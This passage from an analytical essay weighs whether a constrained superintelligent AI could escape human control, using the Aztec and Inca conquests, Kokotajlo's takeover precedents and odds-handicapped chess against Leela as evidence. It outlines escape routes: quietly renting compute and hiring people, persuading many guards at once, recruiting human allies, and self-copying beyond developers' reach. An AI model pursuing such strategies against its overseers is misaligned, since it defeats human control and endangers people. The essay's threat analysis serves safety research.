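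Defenders can also look for weaknesses before anyone uses them. AI companies did this with the encryption flaws of December 2026, so the period *R* in the formula began early. It helped that their strongest models were not working against them. Defenders who used a superintelligence to guard against a superintelligence would need some reason to trust it, and a weaker AI that they did trust might overlook the same routes they did.

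### Strategies that need nothing new

Most of these delays apply to technologies rather than strategies. A strategy uses means that already exist, so other people have already done the years of testing and building. The founders of the first money-market fund had to register a company and find savers, but the Treasury bills and mutual funds they relied on had existed for decades.

An AI system with an internet connection could use many existing services. It could rent computers by the hour, order parts from factories that build to a customer's design, and pay people for odd jobs, and these purchases would look like any other customer's.

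Some of the limits Amodei describes also apply to strategies. A system that wants to persuade a guard needs facts about that guard, and may not be able to get them by thinking. It also has to wait for the guard to reply. If the guard takes up 55 minutes of an hour-long conversation, a system that replied instantly would finish only five minutes sooner. But it could hold the same conversation with a thousand people at once, and would need only one of them to agree. These delays last hours or weeks, while those for a new weapon can last years, so people have far less time to notice a strategy and respond.

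A strategy can also be the first step towards a technology. In Bostrom's example, engineers build the AI's attractive device for it. They supply the laboratory, materials and money, and do all the conspicuous work openly because they think the project is theirs. The strategy doesn't make the device quicker to build, but while the work went on, people would see a popular new product on its way to market. They would have no reason to stop it unless someone understood the design.

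## When a smaller side with better technology has won

A constrained AI system would start with far fewer resources than the people constraining it, but premises 3 and 4 imply that it could still get past them. Writers who think this plausible often point to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men with better weapons overthrew empires of millions. Chess is an easier comparison to measure, because people can start a strong program with pieces missing and count how often it still wins.

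### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million subjects. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought Cortés at first and then joined him. In November Cortés entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. The following spring Spanish soldiers massacred Aztec nobles at a festival. The city's people revolted and in June drove the Spanish out, killing hundreds of them.

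Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. Cortés came back in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards, tens of thousands of local allies and 13 small warships, which his carpenters had built for the lake around the city. He took the city in August after a siege of nearly three months.

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men. In November 1532 he took 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback, to a meeting he had arranged with the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in the Andes. Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby, but he came into the town square with a few thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards charged out of the surrounding buildings, killed many of them and captured Atahualpa without losing a man. His generals kept obeying him for months while he was a prisoner. Pizarro collected a huge ransom and executed him anyway. The Incas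 had just fought a civil war, and many on the losing side welcomed the Spaniards.

Steel and horses helped the Spanish defeat the Aztec and Inca empires more than guns did. Aztec blades of volcanic glass were very sharp but broke against metal. Neither empire had horses, so their foot soldiers did not know how to stop a cavalry charge. A Spanish soldier needed about two minutes to reload his gun, so he fought mostly with a sword. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall credits the conquest mainly to disease, divisions among the native peoples, and steel. He thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one of these had been missing.

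Experience also helped. Pizarro knew how Cortés had seized Moctezuma and did the same to Atahualpa, who had apparently never heard of the Aztecs. Both men were also lucky. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and persuaded most of its soldiers to join him.

Much of this story comes from the winners. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented a violent and exploitative project as a just war. Conquistadors who wanted rewards from the king also had a reason to exaggerate the size of the armies they had beaten.

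### Kokotajlo's three precedents

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, used these conquests in a 2020 post, *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, to argue that an AI starting in one laboratory would not necessarily need godlike technology to take over. The conquistadors' technology was far from godlike, and they were never stronger than everyone else combined. He was responding to people who thought an AI would need such technology because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

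His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who set out to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports. He usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, though he got more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. The post counts his plan as complete by 1513. That overstates his success, since he failed that year to capture Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, but he still achieved a great deal with few men. Seasonal winds kept merchant ships to predictable routes, so a small fleet with heavy guns could control much of the trade from a few harbours.

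In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave the same year, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey. A small force wins a battle, gains allies, and uses them to win a bigger one. A force of 500 that doubled after every victory would pass 100,000 after eight. By his figures, native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army, or about 44,000 people if there were 900 Spaniards.

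For premise 3, this means a system might get past its constraints by helping people who want something from it defeat their rivals. Kokotajlo suggests that the first conflict might be between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, and that the advisers might end up in charge of the winning side.

#### Objections

Critics of the post mostly objected that disease explained the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had no help from disease, and that even a 90 percent loss of strength would leave the other conquests hard to explain. If 500 men face an empire of five million, they are outnumbered 10,000 to one, and after a 90 percent loss they are still outnumbered 1,000 to one. One critic answered that a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people may have no working government or army left, so dividing its strength by ten badly understates the damage.

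The order of events in Mexico supports both sides of the argument. Cortés entered the Aztec capital, captured Moctezuma and partly controlled the city before smallpox arrived. But the Aztecs drove him out less than eight months after he entered, before the disease reached the city, and he conquered them only after it had.

If 49 of every 50 soldiers were local allies, it is misleading to say that a few hundred Spaniards beat an empire. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably have seen the siege as their own war, with useful foreign help. Still, Spain ended up ruling Mexico, though its officials governed through local nobles for a long time. The Tlaxcalans gained privileges but lost their independence, which is roughly what Kokotajlo fears would happen to people who ally with an AI.

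As with broken treaties, the choice of cases matters. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. His force also had steel and horses, but there was no empire nearby to take over or rich capital to live off.

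Readers also disagreed about whether Atahualpa could have foreseen the ambush. One said that the conquistadors were a weak case of cognitive uncontainability for the Incas, because kidnapping an emperor at a parley was outside the Incas' frame of reference. Another pointed out that the Incas understood deception well. On that view, Atahualpa could have foreseen the ambush but didn't. Anyone who had heard what happened to Moctezuma could have guarded against it, so a warning would have helped Atahualpa more than several thousand extra soldiers.

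### Armies that held off better weapons

The Spaniards sometimes lost, even with the same advantages. After Pizarro's conquest, Inca rebels learned to trap Spanish columns in narrow mountain valleys, where horses could not charge, and to roll boulders down on them. The rebels kept an independent state in the mountains until 1572. The last Maya kingdom held out until 1697, partly because the Maya had no single emperor to capture.

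The Māori of New Zealand did even better for a time. In April 1864 about 1,700 British troops attacked some 230 Māori at a fort called Gate Pā. The British, who had far more artillery, bombarded the fort for most of a day while the defenders sheltered in trenches and covered dugouts. When the assault party came in, the defenders fired at close range, killing or wounding more than 100 men. They slipped away that night.

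*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay by a non-historian, suggests that the Māori had successes because they quickly acquired firearms through trade, built sophisticated fortifications, and had leaders who could organise large forces. They had also had decades of contact with Europeans before the main wars, whereas Atahualpa had only one afternoon of contact. This supports premise 4's emphasis on time. Two months after Gate Pā, the British caught many of the same fighters at Te Ranga before they had finished digging their defences, and beat them badly, and the Māori eventually lost most of their land.

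According to the same essay, it is hard to say even centuries later what Moctezuma should have done. If he had killed Cortés, a larger expedition might have followed. If he had made peace at once, he might have saved lives or simply lost his empire sooner. People facing a superintelligence might be just as unsure what to do and lose time deciding.

### Chess with missing pieces

Nobody can rerun the siege of Tenochtitlan without smallpox to see whether the outcome would change, but chess players can repeat a contest as often as they like. A strong player can give a weak one "odds" by starting without a piece.

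*When do brains beat brawn in chess* reports its author's games against the chess program Stockfish, which played with some of its pieces removed. The author's rating was about 1,100 and Stockfish's was about 3,550. A player with a 400-point lead should score about 91 percent, so the author's chance of winning a normal game was roughly one in a million. With Stockfish missing its queen, the author won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, the author won about half. With only a rook missing, the author needed about 50 games to win one.

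The winning method was to exchange pieces of equal value. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, or 30 percent more. Once both sides have lost all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, or 50 percent more. Exchanges also leave fewer pieces for setting traps, which makes the domain less rich in the sense used for premise 1.

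The post concluded that some resource gaps are too big for any amount of intelligence to overcome. This is surely true, but the experiment gave the wrong estimate of how big such a gap has to be.

#### A program that expects mistakes

Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well. When it is a queen down, it therefore rates almost every move as losing and has little basis for choosing the one that would confuse a human. Developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, changed this assumption.

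Developers trained special versions of the chess program Leela to play without particular pieces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that training each version took between 100,000 and 500,000 games, typically against networks that imitate human players.

A change to Leela's search also helped. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) explains that Leela used to get worse at queen odds if it searched for too long, because it kept finding replies that a weaker opponent would miss. Under Joshi's method, Leela searches each of the opponent's turns only briefly before fixing its estimate of how likely each reply is, while it continues to search its own moves in depth. In tests against a fixed opponent, the old search won 35 percent of queen-odds games when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25 percent when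 it examined 20,000. The new search won 58 percent at 800 positions and 82 percent at 20,000.

#### Results

The table covers games against strong players. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports the 2024 matches, and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers the slow games, and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) covers a contest in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight.

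| Leela's handicap | Human side | Human's time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, before special training | David Navara, grandmaster | Mostly minutes | Navara won 6, lost 2, drew 2 |
| Knight, after special training | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | Mostly minutes | Liang won 1, lost 6, drew 7 |
| Knight | Nakamura | Minutes | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Minutes | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players rated about 1,900 to 2,463 | 90 minutes or more | Leela won 18, lost 5, drew 8 |
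| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Minutes | Xiong won 20–14 |
| Queen | Nakamura | About a minute | Drawn match |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings and played Leela nine months apart. Leela had the same handicap both times, so most of the change in the result probably came from its learning to play for human mistakes. Anyone who had used the earlier match to set a safe handicap would have been wrong by the end of the year. Designers who test a constraint against an AI that is not really trying to get past it could make the same error.

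The games also show that even a large advantage has to be used well. In Jerusalem, nobody with an accuracy score below 97 percent beat Leela, and some people lost with scores above 90. A computer playing perfectly with an extra rook would almost certainly beat any opponent, including a superintelligence. In that sense, Leela had no winning strategy when the game began and gained one through its opponents' errors. Premise 3 can therefore become true during a contest even if the constraint looked sound in theory.

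#### What extra time is worth

Extra time helped the humans more than a larger handicap did. Leela moves quickly whatever the time limit, so a longer game mainly gives the human more time to think. At rook odds, it performed like a player rated 2,909 in fast games against some of the world's top 50 grandmasters, but like one rated only 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The gap is partly due to weaker opponents accepting early draws, but even against the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela performed at 2,417, almost 500 points lower than in the fast games. Changing the handicap from a knight to a rook matters less. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games an evenly matched opponent would be rated about 2,600 at knight odds and 2,400 at rook odds.

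Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated well below Nakamura, did much better than him at knight odds because he had an hour for each game. Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), so he could no longer lose the match. If extra time helps people similarly outside chess, making an AI wait while they think would be one of the more valuable constraints.

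A big enough handicap can outweigh superior skill. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games, beat the chess engine Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The post's statistics probably slightly overstate Leela's strength, because people who win easily tend to stop or choose a harder setting, and many copy its fast pace and play carelessly.

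### Where the comparisons fail

The people of Tenochtitlan had not built Cortés, and they could not switch him off, read his letters or test a copy of him in isolation before letting him in. Ships from the Caribbean also brought him more men, horses and gunpowder. A constrained AI, by contrast, starts on computers that other people own, using electricity they pay for. The chess post makes this point about a rogue AI caught early, noting that it would be hard to outthink a missile aimed at its servers. The comparison with Cortés becomes much closer if an AI can copy itself to machines its developers do not control, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

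The conquistadors also brought finished technology. Europeans had spent centuries improving steel, ships and saddles, and the Spaniards only had to carry them across the Atlantic. Even the warships on the lake followed familiar designs. An AI that relied on a new weapon would first have to build it, so the conquests are better evidence about strategies than about technologies. The Spaniards' deadliest advantage was disease, which they had not planned and did not understand, and an AI could not count on a similar accident.

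Chess leaves out most of what made the conquests possible. Both players see the whole board, take turns and follow rules that neither can change. Leela cannot invent a new piece, hide one or recruit its opponent's pieces, whereas Cortés won largely by persuading other people's soldiers to join him. These restrictions all hold back the more intelligent side, so a superintelligence might overcome a larger disadvantage in the world than Leela can on a board. But the disadvantage could also be far larger, and nobody knows what handicap in chess would be equivalent to human control of the world's power stations and armies.

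Chess players also get to lose and try again, whereas Moctezuma never got a second meeting with Cortés on the same terms. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day against Leela, and he said that earlier practice against the version without a queen had helped him. He eventually won the challenge and its $300 prize.
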